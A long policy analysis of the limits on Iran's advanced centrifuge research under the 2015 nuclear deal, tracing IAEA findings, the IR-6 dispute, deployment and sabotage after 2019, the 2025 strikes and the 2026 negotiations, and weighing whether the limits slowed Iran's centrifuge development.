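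Albright and Stricker (2016), in *Iranian Atomic Energy Organization Attempted Carbon Fiber Procurement*, reported that Iran's atomic energy organisation had also tried to buy tons of controlled carbon fibre from a foreign supplier after Implementation Day. The supplier and its government refused. The Institute thought Iran already had enough to replace its existing advanced rotors and would need no more for several years, so the request suggested larger plans.

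Making requests was apparently not a violation, since Iran did not have to report them to the Joint Commission. Albright called this a loophole, because Iran could approach one country after another until it found a careless one. He wanted Iran to report every request.

### The IAEA report of May 2019

On 31 May 2019 the IAEA raised questions about the limits on advanced centrifuges for the first time, according to *Iran's centrifuge use questioned by UN atomic watchdog*, an Associated Press story in the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Earlier reports had described Iran's research as "within the limits defined in the JCPOA". The agency now wrote that Iran was using "centrifuges specified in the JCPOA", which confirmed the models but not the numbers, which the report gave in a footnote.

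| Model | Allowed on uranium in May 2019 | Installed | Tested with uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-4 | One machine and a cascade of up to 10 | Up to 11 | Up to 11 |
| IR-5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IR-6 | Single machines and a cascade of roughly 10 | Up to 33 | Up to 10 |
| IR-8 | 3, if the plan's stages were of equal length | 1 | 1 |

Only the IR-6 was in dispute. Iran had installed up to 33 of these centrifuges and fed uranium to no more than 10. Salehi had said in April that Iran was installing a chain of 20. A senior diplomat told the Associated Press that the chain was not yet receiving uranium and that the IAEA had sealed its feed line. The IAEA wrote only that "technical discussions" about the IR-6 were continuing.

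Jackie Wolcott, the American ambassador to the IAEA, told its board on 11 June that Iran was in "clear violation" of the deal, citing the change in wording. Iran maintained that it was allowed to install the machines. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses Iran Prematurely of Violating Nuclear Deal*, European diplomats called the question a "gray area", and Russia's ambassador called the American remarks "irresponsible". An official from one of the remaining parties told Davenport that Iran was "pushing the limits" but probably not violating the deal (*Iran Moves Toward Breaching Nuclear Limits*, 2019).

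Iran's case rested on the difference between installing a centrifuge and testing it. The Arms Control Association pointed out that neither Annex I nor the leaked plan appeared to specify when Iran could install more IR-6s. Iran was allowed to test roughly 20 from about April 2020, so it had installed the next cascade a year before it could test it.

Two other rules made this harder to defend. Iran could run mechanical tests on only two single IR-6s, so most of the new machines were not allowed to spin. Sealing the feed line kept uranium out but would not have prevented spinning, and the IAEA did not report whether the machines were spinning. Annex I also limited production to what the permitted research required, and Iran did not yet need a cascade it could not use for another year. Wolcott's "clear" was therefore too strong, but the objection rested on more than a change of wording.

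The IAEA still reported that Iran had conducted its "enrichment activities" in line with its confidential plan, although Davenport wrote that the agency had also dropped its usual statement that the research followed the plan. Both statements can be true if the agency did not count an idle centrifuge as an enrichment activity.

Iran's defenders could also point out that it was keeping to the limits that mattered most for breakout time. The IAEA found no more than 5,060 IR-1s in the main plant, no enrichment above 3.67 percent, and a stock of 174.1 kilograms of enriched uranium against a limit of 202.8 (the uranium contained in 300 kilograms of UF6). Iran had accumulated no enriched uranium from its research. The Congressional Research Service (2018) had reported that the IAEA verified that Iran had implemented various restrictions on enrichment. Even Albright, who did not think Iran was in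 full compliance in 2017, found it difficult to argue that its violations justified restoring sanctions.

The parties had created the Joint Commission to settle such questions, and Albright agreed that judging compliance was a matter for the Commission and its governments, not the IAEA. The Commission had already issued decisions that it described, in words quoted by IRNA, as "a common understanding of the scope" of the commitments. But the United States had given up its seat when it left the deal, so it could no longer bring its accusation to the Commission. The next meeting was due on 28 June. By late September Iran was no longer observing the research limits, and the IAEA was listing a cascade of 20 IR-6s alongside the original cascade of 10.

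### "Roughly", "consistent" and "intermediate"

Annex I did not define an "intermediate" cascade, and the confidential plan put "roughly" in front of its numbers. The negotiators may have wanted some flexibility, since the exact number of machines in a small cascade depends on how engineers arrange its stages. A limit of "up to 11" would have provided that flexibility without letting Iran argue for 15.

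The word "consistent" caused a different kind of problem, because counting rotors could not settle whether Iran had complied. Inspectors could establish that Iran had eight IR-8 rotors, but whether eight was consistent with the plan depended on how many would break, which nobody knew in advance. A fixed allowance of spares, like the one for the IR-1, would have avoided the argument, but the parties would have had to decide early how many broken rotors they would let Iran replace.

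The 2019 dispute was over whether installing a centrifuge counted as testing it. The plan limited how many IR-6s Iran could test, and Iran installed 20 more without feeding them uranium. A limit on installed machines would have covered this and would have been easier to check, because inspectors can count centrifuges without working out how they are being used.

The deal's limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, shows how much difference a specific number made. On 8 November 2016 the IAEA found and reported that Iran had 130.1 tonnes, 0.1 tonnes over the 130-tonne limit. Less than two weeks later Iran shipped 11 tonnes to Oman. Albright and Stricker objected that the heavy water in Oman should still count toward the limit because Iran owned it, so even with a numerical limit, the parties had not agreed on what counted toward it.

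## Iran's advanced centrifuges since 2019

Apart from the disputes over the IR-6 and IR-8, Iran kept to the deal's research limits for about three years and eight months of the planned ten years. By February 2025 it had installed more than 13,000 advanced centrifuges, while the deal would have allowed it to run about 70 on uranium. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025, and inspectors have not returned to them since.

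### The end of the limits

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, but Iran kept to the main limits for another year. According to the IAEA's report of 31 May 2025, Iran began to abandon its commitments "on a step-by-step basis" on 8 May 2019 and stopped carrying them out altogether on 23 February 2021. In the summer of 2019 it exceeded the limits on its stock of enriched uranium and on the enrichment level. In September 2019 it dropped the research limits and began collecting enriched uranium from its test lines instead of recombining the streams.

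Iran presented these steps as reversible if it received the promised sanctions relief. It could dilute or export the uranium and dismantle the cascades, but its engineers would keep what they had learned. The Institute for Science and International Security wrote in its 2021 survey that these gains "cannot be reversed or erased".

In November 2019 Iran began installing centrifuge models that the deal had not allowed it to build. The Institute counted seven such models, none of which were in the long-term plan. Models outside the deal's list included the IR-9, the IR-s and several variants of the IR-6 and IR-8.

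The new models appeared so quickly that the Institute thought Iran had kept developing centrifuges while the deal was in force, and had secretly sped up the work by May 2018 at the latest. Continued development was not necessarily a violation, because only prototypes needed the Joint Commission's approval. The two months from September to November 2019 seem too short to design and build a new centrifuge from scratch, but might be enough to assemble one from finished drawings, especially a variant that shares parts with an older model. A machine's presence in the pilot plant also proves little about how well it works, since the IR-8 there in 2013 was an empty casing.

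Iran made little progress with most of the new models. By November 2021 the IR-6m, IR-6sm and IR-8s were no longer listed at any enrichment plant, although the IR-s was producing some enriched uranium. In May 2025 inspectors found only two models from outside the deal's list, the IR-8B and the IR-9. Iran was testing one machine of each and keeping no enriched uranium from them. The Institute thought Iran was developing far too many types for an economic programme and had announced some of the longest machines mainly to impress people at home.

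### Sabotage and recovery

Sabotage slowed the build-up at first. In 2020 an attack wrecked the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center at Natanz, which Iran had designed to make up to several thousand advanced centrifuges a year. In April 2021 another attack hit the main underground plant at Natanz and affected half of its IR-2m and IR-1 cascades. The number of installed cascades stayed the same, but many of their centrifuges may have been destroyed. The component workshop at Karaj was attacked in June 2021.

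The Institute estimated that these losses cut Iran's production capacity to several hundred advanced centrifuges a year. Iran began to recover within months. Salehi said in April 2021 that Iran had set up a temporary hall to replace the one it had lost. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Institute, the Karaj site resumed limited work in August and had made parts for at least 170 advanced centrifuges by mid-November, about enough for one production-scale cascade. For the longer term, Iran was planning a deeply buried assembly plant near Natanz with about the same capacity as the one destroyed in 2020.

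Despite the attacks, Iran had about 1,889 advanced centrifuges installed in September 2021 and 2,101 by mid-November, more than before the deal. Many of the IR-2ms replaced machines that Iran had removed in 2016. Iran had never installed so many IR-4s and IR-6s, so most of those machines had to be new. The advanced models' combined enrichment capacity had overtaken that of the IR-1s in May. By November, Iran had a third as many advanced centrifuges as IR-1s, but the advanced machines had about 48 percent more total capacity.

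In April 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapon grade. It used IR-4s and IR-6s, although it had much more experience running the IR-1 and IR-2m in large cascades. The IR-4 and IR-6 were among the models that the deal had let Iran keep testing with uranium, while the IR-2m sat in storage. Those years of testing may have given Iran confidence in the two models, but access to materials could also explain the choice. The Institute thought Iran had trouble buying the tightly controlled materials that the IR-2m needs, and had been better at evading controls on those for the IR-4 and IR-6.

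For the same reason, the Institute expected the IR-4 and IR-6 to matter more than the IR-2m in large-scale deployment. It projected that Iran would have up to 3,381 advanced centrifuges by mid-2022, or somewhat later because of the sabotage. In August 2022 Iran began enriching uranium with IR-6 cascades in the main Natanz plant. But it went on to install more IR-2ms than any other model. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, estimated that Iran had 13,355 advanced centrifuges in February 2025, about half of them IR-2ms.

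Between November 2021 and February 2025, Iran installed an average of nearly 3,500 advanced centrifuges a year. That rate is within the range of annual output planned for the assembly plant destroyed in 2020, which suggests that sabotage slowed the build-up only temporarily. It is unclear when Iran made the machines, because the IAEA could no longer monitor production. Some may have been in storage for a year or more before inspectors saw them installed.

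### Deployment compared with the plan

The table compares Iran's deployment with what the deal and the long-term plan would have allowed on the same dates. The middle column adds up the permitted test cascades and the single IR-4 and IR-5, assuming the stages for the IR-6 and IR-8 were equally long. It excludes any single IR-6s and IR-8s tested alongside the cascades.

| Date | Advanced machines allowed on uranium | What Iran did |
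|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | About 25, of four models | Began installing seven models outside the plan |
| April 2021 | About 42, with no enrichment above 3.67 percent | Began enriching to 60 percent with IR-4s and IR-6s |
| September 2021 | About 42 | Had about 1,889 advanced machines installed |
| November 2021 | About 42 | Had 2,101 installed |
| August 2022 | About 42, all in the pilot plant | Began enriching with IR-6 cascades in the main plant |
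| February 2025 | About 72 | Had 13,355 installed |

The comparison slightly overstates the gap, because Iran was not using all the machines it had installed. In February 2025, 27 of the 39 IR-2m cascades and 12 of the 18 IR-4 cascades in the main plant were enriching uranium. Across all three plants, nearly 9,700 advanced centrifuges were enriching uranium, about 130 times the number the deal would have allowed.

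Albright and colleagues put Iran's total installed enrichment capacity at about 58,800 SWU a year, including 6,500 from IR-1s. The machines enriching uranium accounted for about 43,800 SWU of this. Iran's installed capacity was more than eleven times that of the IR-1s the deal allowed it to use, and four times what the plan would have let it reach by January 2029.

The plan would have allowed Iran one full-scale IR-6 cascade, and not before July 2027. By February 2025, Iran had ten at Fordow alone, where the deal banned all enrichment. In November 2024, Iran told the IAEA that it would install a single cascade of 1,152 IR-6s, between six and seven times the usual size. A rotor that breaks at full speed can destroy neighbouring machines. Albright and colleagues called the proposed cascade a show of "confidence, or overconfidence" in the IR-6. In late May 2025, inspectors found that Iran had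 not yet installed any of its centrifuges.

Iran also abandoned the deal's distinction between research and production. It set up a new area of the pilot plant, with 18 lines, in the underground hall at Natanz. Three lines were for testing machines singly and in cascades of various sizes. Iran called the other 15 "R&D production lines" and planned to use them for intermediate and full cascades of up to 174 machines. In May 2025, according to the IAEA, three full cascades of IR-6s and one of IR-2ms were running there and adding to Iran's stock of enriched uranium. In the old part of the pilot plant, two linked cascades of IR-4s and IR-6s, also on "R&D production lines", were enriching uranium to 60 percent.

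In the same month, however, Iran was still running small test cascades of 10, 19 and 20 IR-6 machines in the old pilot plant, about the sizes the deal had allowed in its first eight and a half years. Iran evidently still found them useful even when nothing prevented it from using larger ones.

From February to May 2025, a small part of this capacity, about 350 IR-6s at Fordow, produced 166.6 kilograms of UF6 enriched to 60 percent, nine-tenths of Iran's output at that level. So few centrifuges could produce this much because, from December 2024, Iran fed them uranium already enriched to 20 percent instead of 5 percent, which meant most of the separative work had been done beforehand. Albright and colleagues estimated in March 2025 that Fordow could produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a first bomb in less than a week, whereas the deal had aimed for a year. By then the stock of highly enriched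 uranium affected this breakout time more than the number of centrifuges did, although Iran had needed the centrifuges to build up that stock.

### Air strikes and the end of the deal

Inspectors last counted the centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow on 27 and 28 May 2025. On 13 June Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating at the time.

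The strikes removed most or all of the enrichment capacity that inspectors had been able to see, but no one outside Iran can say how many centrifuges it has left, because the IAEA had lost track of rotor production four years before the strikes. With an up-to-date inventory of rotors, the attackers and the inspectors could at least have compared the wreckage with a known total.

A secret plant would need few centrifuges. The Institute calculated in 2021 that 650 IR-6s, about four cascades, could use Iran's uranium stocks at the time to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in about a month. Iran had much more 60 percent enriched uranium by 2025, so fewer centrifuges would now be enough if it can still use that material.

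The deal ended a few months after the bombing. France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the process of restoring UN sanctions in late August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. On 18 October, the day the Security Council resolution behind the deal had been due to expire, Iran declared that the deal's nuclear restrictions no longer applied.

This made little practical difference to centrifuge research at first, because Iran had been ignoring the testing limits for six years and most of them would have ended in January 2026 anyway. The more serious loss was Iran's commitment to allow monitoring of rotors and bellows until 2036. Iran had already stopped allowing the monitoring, but while the commitment stood, a restored deal could have revived it.

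War began again on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other Iranian cities. People's Daily's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) dates a ceasefire to 8 April and a memorandum on ending the war to 18 June. The memorandum gave Iran and the United States 60 days to agree on Iran's nuclear programme and the removal of sanctions, but the period ended on 17 August without a deal. In early December the Strait of Hormuz was still closed, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the memorandum remained an "available basis" for negotiations.

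The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) judged that the 2025 strikes had set Iran's programme back but left key materials and technologies intact, and that the 2026 attacks had not fundamentally changed the programme's status. The Association opposed the war and had long supported the 2015 deal, but the IAEA's difficulties give some support to its view that bombing had not resolved the problem.

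### What inspectors have seen

By mid-November 2026, inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites. Murphy reports that in the previous quarter they inspected only the Bushehr power reactor, which was undamaged. Iran had not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium.

Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. In a confidential report of 13 November, the IAEA said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to the Reuters story *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Al-Monitor, 2026). Diplomats thought the plant was in a tunnel network at Isfahan, which was among the targets.

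The plant may never have held a working centrifuge. Iran had declared it only a day before the attack, and a declared site can still be empty. But Iran could also use it to install surviving centrifuges or ones it had made since 2021 without the IAEA's knowledge. One visit could probably show whether any centrifuges were there at the time, but not whether Iran had others elsewhere.

Iran and the Western powers disagree about who is responsible for the lack of inspections. At the November meeting of the IAEA's board, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited the agency's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued there that blaming Iran for the disruption confused the victim with the aggressor, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military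 threats* (2026). In August, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had said that inspectors could not enter damaged sites until a protocol for wartime inspections was approved, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

Inspections stopped in June 2025 because of the bombing, and Iran understandably fears that information about surviving equipment could guide another attack. But the gap in centrifuge records had already begun more than four years earlier.

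### Centrifuge research in the current proposals

The proposals reported in 2026 mostly concern enrichment and stocks of enriched uranium. None of the published accounts mentions a limit on centrifuge research like those in the 2015 deal. The full texts are not public, so negotiators may have discussed such limits without anyone reporting it.

Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026) reports that the talks in June covered limits on enrichment, the uranium stockpile, the dismantling of key nuclear sites and snap inspections. According to UZA's *Eron yadroviy dasturi bo‘yicha yangi kelishuv loyihasi muhokamada* (2026), an Uzbek summary of a New York Times article, the United States first asked for a complete halt to enrichment for 20 years, Iran offered 10, and American officials thought they might settle on 15.

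A complete halt to enrichment would limit production far more strictly than the 2015 deal did. Its effect on research would depend on how the text defined enrichment. Testing a centrifuge with uranium separates the isotopes, but Iran could argue that a test produces no enriched uranium if the streams are recombined. Spinning a rotor without uranium, designing a new model and making its parts would not count as enrichment on any ordinary reading. Dismantling key sites could restrict some of this work if the sites included centrifuge workshops, but the reports do not specify which sites the negotiators had in mind.

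The draft of the June memorandum was vaguer. Xinhua's *Key takeaways from 14-point draft U.S.-Iran memorandum seen by media* (2026) reports that Iran would "maintain the status quo on its nuclear program" until a final agreement, which would also decide what would happen to the enriched material. Read broadly, that promise would rule out new centrifuge models and new test cascades. But the draft, as summarised, did not define the status quo, and inspectors could not have described it because they had not seen the plants for a year. An Iranian official quoted in Geo News' *Iran says draft US deal includes oil sanctions waiver, nuclear limits* (2026) said Iran would dilute its enriched uranium at home, which would not affect centrifuges.

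By November the mediators were considering limited enrichment instead of a halt. Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), relaying the broadcaster Al Arabiya, described a proposal from Qatar and Pakistan to cap enrichment at 3.67 percent, the same level as in the 2015 deal. The article mentioned no limit on the number or type of centrifuges. It is weak evidence for the details, because Sputnik is Russian state media and was relaying anonymous sources. Other reporting gave even less detail. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future* noted that officials confirmed "concrete proposals" but would not describe them, and that Iran had sent its own proposal through Qatar.

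The talks had stalled again by 21 November. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and not resume enrichment, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026), which also relied on Al Arabiya. Araghchi was willing to negotiate over the 60 percent uranium but refused to send it abroad.

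There is a reasonable case for dealing with Iran's uranium stocks and enrichment before its centrifuge research. The uranium enriched to 60 percent is the shortest route to a bomb, and no one outside Iran knows where all of it is. Centrifuge research matters less as long as Iran has no working plant where it could use the results.

Advanced centrifuge development would matter again if Iran rebuilt its enrichment plants. A plant with the capacity Iran had installed in February 2025 could produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in about a month, even with no stockpile of enriched uranium. Capping enrichment at 3.67 percent would not limit the size of such a plant or the centrifuge models in it. If Iran halted all enrichment for 15 years but research was not restricted, it could spend that time improving its centrifuges without uranium, then resume enrichment with better machines.

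In 2021, when governments were trying to restore the 2015 deal, the Institute proposed stricter limits. It estimated that storing Iran's advanced centrifuges would give a breakout time of only five to six months, half the original target, and recommended destroying them. It also called for a moratorium on centrifuge research and on building and operating centrifuge factories. Inspectors would need access to the workshops to verify a moratorium, and a new inventory of rotors to detect secret production. According to Sputnik's account of the November proposal, the parties were discussing the inspectors' return but had not yet agreed on what the inspectors could examine.

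## Did the limits slow improvement in centrifuge quality?

Critics of the deal point to the thousands of advanced centrifuges that Iran installed after 2019 and conclude that the testing limits achieved little. Defenders reply that Iran installed them only after it had dropped the limits. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because "slowed" could mean that Iran installed fewer advanced machines, tested fewer models, gained less experience with large cascades, or ended up with centrifuges that produced less or broke more often. There is good public evidence on the number of machines but little on their output and reliability, which are the real measures of quality.

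### Numbers and models

The fullest public record is the 2021 survey by the Institute for Science and International Security, which compiles what the Institute had learned about each model over fifteen years. The survey gives quarterly counts of the advanced centrifuges at Iran's three enrichment plants and estimates how much each model produces. The counts rest largely on IAEA reports and are solid, but Iranian secrecy makes the output estimates hard to check.

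By these counts, the number of installed advanced centrifuges rose until 2013, held steady, fell sharply in 2016 and began to rise again in the autumn of 2019, faster than before the deal. The Institute attributes the three-year lull to the deal's limits. That is hard to dispute, since Iran removed the machines under the deal and inspectors monitored them in storage. *Updated Highlights of Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges for December 2022* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2022) found that Iran installed four times as many advanced centrifuges in the year to November 2022 as in the two years to November 2020.

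A lull in installation need not be a lull in quality, because engineers can improve a centrifuge while running only a few of them. The number of models under test is a little more informative, and it barely changed. In May 2015, according to an IAEA report quoted by the Washington Institute, Iran was feeding uranium into four advanced models at the pilot plant: the IR-2m, IR-4, IR-6 and IR-6s. In May 2019 it was again testing four. The IR-2m and IR-6s had dropped out, and the IR-5 and the far more ambitious IR-8 had come in. (The 2015 list is not a picture of unrestricted research, because the interim agreement was already in force.)

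In November 2019 Salehi said that Iran had 15 types of new-generation centrifuge, up from 5 before the deal, and that it had made some of them in the previous two months, according to Iran Watch's *Dr. Salehi Describes Advanced Nuclear Industry Achievements* (2019). But the number of models is weak evidence of progress. Iran Watch counted only one machine each of the most ambitious models, the IR-7, IR-8 and IR-9, at the declared plants in May 2025.

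Iran also improved its centrifuge design software, which the deal did not restrict. In MEMRI's *Iranian Atomic Energy Chief Ali Akbar Salehi Reviews Iran's Nuclear Capabilities* (2019), a translated television interview, Salehi called this software his organisation's greatest achievement of the past four or five years. He said his engineers had written a 200,000-line program to model the gas inside a centrifuge and a 90,000-line program to model the motion of the rotor. He said elsewhere that Iran had lacked proper software when it designed the IR-8, and that its progress had been "highly experimental".

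The length of a simulation program doesn't show how accurate it is, and engineers need test results to check it against. But they can get many of those results from single machines and small cascades, and the deal allowed both. If Salehi's description is fair, the limits may have led Iran to shift some of its effort from testing to design. That would also help explain why so many new models appeared within weeks of Iran dropping the limits.

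### Experience with full cascades

The limits most clearly affected large cascades. From January 2016 to September 2019, Iran is known to have run no cascade of more than about 15 advanced centrifuges with uranium.

The ban came late in the testing of the IR-2m and IR-4, however. When the limits began in January 2016, Iran's full test cascade of IR-2ms was a little over four years old and its IR-4 cascade a little over two. Salehi had once described two years as the normal trial for a full cascade before mass production. By that standard both models had completed their testing, although Iran had fed them uranium only intermittently.

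Salehi made this claim himself in an interview on 30 January 2019, translated by MEMRI (2019), a group that monitors Middle Eastern media. He said that Iran had finished testing the IR-2m and IR-4, had all the results, and could "easily" mass-produce both models. He exaggerated when he said the tests had lasted more than 12 years, since both models first ran in early 2009. But Behrouz Kamalvandi, his organisation's spokesman, said something similar that September, when Iran began reactivating the two old cascades. In MEMRI's *Spokesman of Iranian Atomic Energy Agency Behrouz Kamalvandi* (2019), he says that Iran had finished researching them but that more research was "to our benefit".

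Later events support what Salehi said about manufacturing. By Iran Watch's count, the IR-2m and IR-4 made up more than three quarters of the advanced centrifuges installed in May 2025. His word "easily" is more doubtful, because Iran seems to have had trouble getting the steel for the IR-2m.

The IR-6 is a better test of the limits, because it had reached only small cascades when the negotiators restricted it. The IR-2m had taken about two and a half years to get from small cascades to a full one, and the IR-4 about four and a half. At those rates, the IR-6, which was in small cascades by August 2013, would have reached a full cascade between early 2016 and early 2018. According to Voûte and Lincy, Iran was testing a cascade of 72 IR-6s by early 2020 and 135 by June. Iran was therefore between two and four and a half years behind its earlier pace. The interim agreement had held the IR-6 back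 for two of the years since 2013, so the final deal can't account for the whole delay.

Once free of the limits, Iran went from 10 machines to 135 in about nine months. It could also make up the lost running time quickly. Ten IR-6s running from January 2016 to September 2019 would have accumulated about 37 machine-years, which a 164-machine cascade can match in under three months. Iran could not speed up the discovery of faults that take years to develop. But for anything that depends on the number of machines running, a few years of small cascades set a country back only slightly if it can build a large one as soon as the restriction ends.

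### Output per machine

The table compares the Institute's estimates from before and after the limits. Each is an average per machine in a production-scale cascade, in SWU per year.

| Model | 2016 figure | 2021 figure |
|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| IR-2m | 3.7 | 3.67 |
| IR-4 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| IR-6 | 6.5 (projected) | about 5.25 |

Neither model shows a gain. The IR-2m's figure did not change, apart from rounding. The IR-4's fell by 13 percent, which could mean that the newer machines were worse or that the Institute had better information. In 2013, a UN panel of experts cited by Voûte and Lincy had already put both at 3 to 4 SWU. The Institute had worried in 2016 that Iran would use the permitted tests to speed up the IR-4's rotor, but the later figures show no sign of this. Iran's newer models got most of their extra output from longer rotors, according to the 2021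 survey, and usually ran slower than carbon fibre allows.

The 2021 figure for the IR-6 was tentative, and in July 2022 Albright and Burkhard found that it was too high. In operation, the IR-6 was reaching about half of the theoretical value for a single machine and two thirds of the output expected in a production-scale cascade. Half of the 8.1 SWU that the Institute had published in 2016 is about 4 SWU. Two thirds of the expected output is 3.5 SWU using the 2021 estimate, or 4.3 SWU using the 2016 projection. By any of these calculations, Iran's supposed third-generation machine was performing about as well as its second-generation one.

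In August 2022 Iran announced six more cascades of IR-2ms, a model it had seemed to be moving away from. In *Iran's Latest Advanced Centrifuge Deployment*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2022) thought this might be another indication that the IR-6 was no more efficient than the older machine. But in November 2022 Iran began using IR-6s at Fordow to enrich uranium from 5 percent to 60 percent, and Albright and colleagues concluded that the IR-6 had become Iran's preferred machine for producing highly enriched uranium.

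Before the deal, Iran had got 6.8 SWU from the IR-6 in single machines and small cascades, or 84 percent of the theoretical value. A drop from 84 percent to about half is the kind of problem that only a large cascade reveals, and the deal had kept Iran from running large cascades. This is the best available evidence that the limits left Iran with a less mature machine, but it is only suggestive. No one had measured a full IR-6 cascade before the deal, so there is no earlier result for comparison, and the IR-6s of 2022 may have differed in design from those of 2015.

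JINSA (2022), a Washington think tank critical of the deal, rated the IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6 at 4.1, 3.7 and 5.8 times the output of an IR-1. These are probably the Institute's 2021 estimates in another form, since dividing those estimates by 0.9 gives the same ratios. The IR-1's performance is far better documented. Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* cites more than a decade of IAEA data on it, and a New York Times report that the United States runs its own cascade of IR-1s to check its assumptions. Nothing comparable is public for the advanced models. As late as June 2024, Albright (2024) warned in *Iran’s Recent Increase in Enrichment Capacity at the Fordow Enrichment Plant* that his breakout estimates "assume that the IR-6 cascades will perform well".

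Reliability is even harder to judge. Salehi told Iranian television in January 2019 that 40 percent of IR-1s had once disintegrated and that less than 1 percent now did. The Institute said IR-1 failure rates were often above 20 percent a year. There are no similar figures from either side for the IR-2m, IR-4 or IR-6.

### The Institute's verdict

The Institute for Science and International Security concluded in 2021 that the deal had reduced the number of IR-2ms and IR-4s temporarily and the number of IR-6s only briefly. It found that the deal "did not slow" Iran's ability to "rapidly produce and deploy" such machines after Iran stopped complying. In the institute's view, Iran had shown that it could restore its old capacity and quickly build beyond it.

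This finding is about manufacturing and installation, though critics often quote it as one about research. Most of the machines Iran deployed were also models that had finished large-scale testing before the deal. Of the roughly 1,850 advanced centrifuges that JINSA listed as operating in February 2022, 82 percent were IR-2ms and IR-4s. Their quick return shows that Iran still had its factories and designs, but it is much weaker evidence on whether limiting the IR-6 to ten machines had slowed that model's development.

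"Rapidly" also needs qualifying for the IR-6. In July 2018 Iran announced a new factory that it said could make rotors for up to 60 IR-6s a day, according to a footnote in Voûte and Lincy. At that rate, the factory would have needed less than two months to make rotors for every IR-6 that Iran had installed by May 2025. In practice, Iran had installed about 545 IR-6s by late May 2022, although Iranian law called for 1,000 by late 2021, according to *Video Walk-Through of Iran’s New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022).

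The Institute also reviewed Iran's record and judged the step from single machines to small cascades to be the critical one. It wrote that the deal allowed this step for the IR-6 and IR-8 from its first year, and that the parties did not enforce the limit on the IR-6 strictly enough. The long-term plan, however, put the first small IR-8 cascade several years later. The Institute concluded that the only way to truly limit centrifuge research is to stop it completely, or at least to agree on a moratorium.

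The Institute had changed its mind since 2014, when it proposed letting Iran test cascades of up to 11 or 12 percent of production size, as long as the machines were no better than an IR-2m. The IR-6 cascade that Iran ran under the deal was about 6 percent of production size, so it would have met the proposed size limit, although the IR-6 itself would have been too powerful. By 2021 the Institute evidently thought that engineers learned more from a small cascade than it had once assumed.

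The permitted tests probably exposed the IR-6's bellows as a weak part and gave Iran time to replace them. When IR-6 centrifuges broke in 2017, Iran had only the small number it was allowed, or slightly more. In January 2021 the IAEA verified that Iran was making metal bellows for the IR-6, which it had earlier declared as having carbon-fibre bellows. Under a moratorium on testing, Iran might have discovered the fault only after 2019, when many more machines would have been at risk.

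But the evidence does not establish that only a halt works. The IR-6 did not perform well in large cascades in 2022, which suggests that small cascades had not taught Iran everything that mattered. A moratorium on testing would also not restrict design software. Iran would have to accept the moratorium too, and the American side had already asked for a temporary suspension without getting one.

### Salehi's ten years

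Salehi gave a different reason for thinking that the limits had not set Iran back. In the January 2019 interview, he said that Iran would have needed about ten years to test its new centrifuges anyway, which was as long as it was limited to enriching with IR-1s. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, quotes him as saying that going from design to operation takes Europeans eight years and Iran ten.

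Iran's record only partly supports this. Iran took only about four years to bring the IR-2m into the main plant, though it had started from a Pakistani design. The IR-6 took much longer. Iran unveiled it in April 2010 and first used it in the main plant in August 2022. By Salehi's rule, it should have been ready around 2020, about two years earlier.

He also had reasons to play down the limits. He had helped negotiate them, and some Iranian media claimed that the deal had weakened the nuclear industry, a charge he called "baseless". It also suited Iran for other countries to think it could restart at any moment. Both motives would lead him to say, as he did in November 2019, that work had "never slowed down".

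His remarks on the IR-8 are more believable because they ran against those interests. In early 2019 he said that his engineers saw problems with the machine every day. He said Iran could build IR-8s in quantity, but it would then repeat its experience with the IR-1, when 40 percent of the machines fell apart. That November he said that after eight years of work Iran had only three IR-8s running. He estimated that the IR-9 was at least ten years from mass production.

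The IR-8 is also the model for which the limits mattered least. Iran had only one installed in May 2025, the same number as in May 2019, although it had dropped the testing limits more than five years earlier. If the limits had been the main obstacle, the number should have grown after Iran dropped them. Iran may have had other priorities by then, but that would also mean something besides the deal was holding the IR-8 back.

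### The case for the defence

Defenders of the deal mainly compare it with what Iran would otherwise have done. The Belfer Center's *Uranium* (2015) said that without an agreement Iran could expand faster, with more and better centrifuges, until breakout time shrank to weeks or days. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Iran Deal Never Expires* (March 2018) credited the deal with "severely reduced R&D" on advanced centrifuges. Ernest Moniz, who had helped negotiate the deal as energy secretary, led the organisation at the time. Another of its graphics said that with no deal Iran would be free to develop and test advanced centrifuges without restriction.

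These statements describe what the rules allowed. They establish that Iran was testing less than it could have, which the numbers on full cascades confirm, but not how much better its centrifuges would have become without the limits. The Belfer Center was also making a forecast, before the deal took effect.

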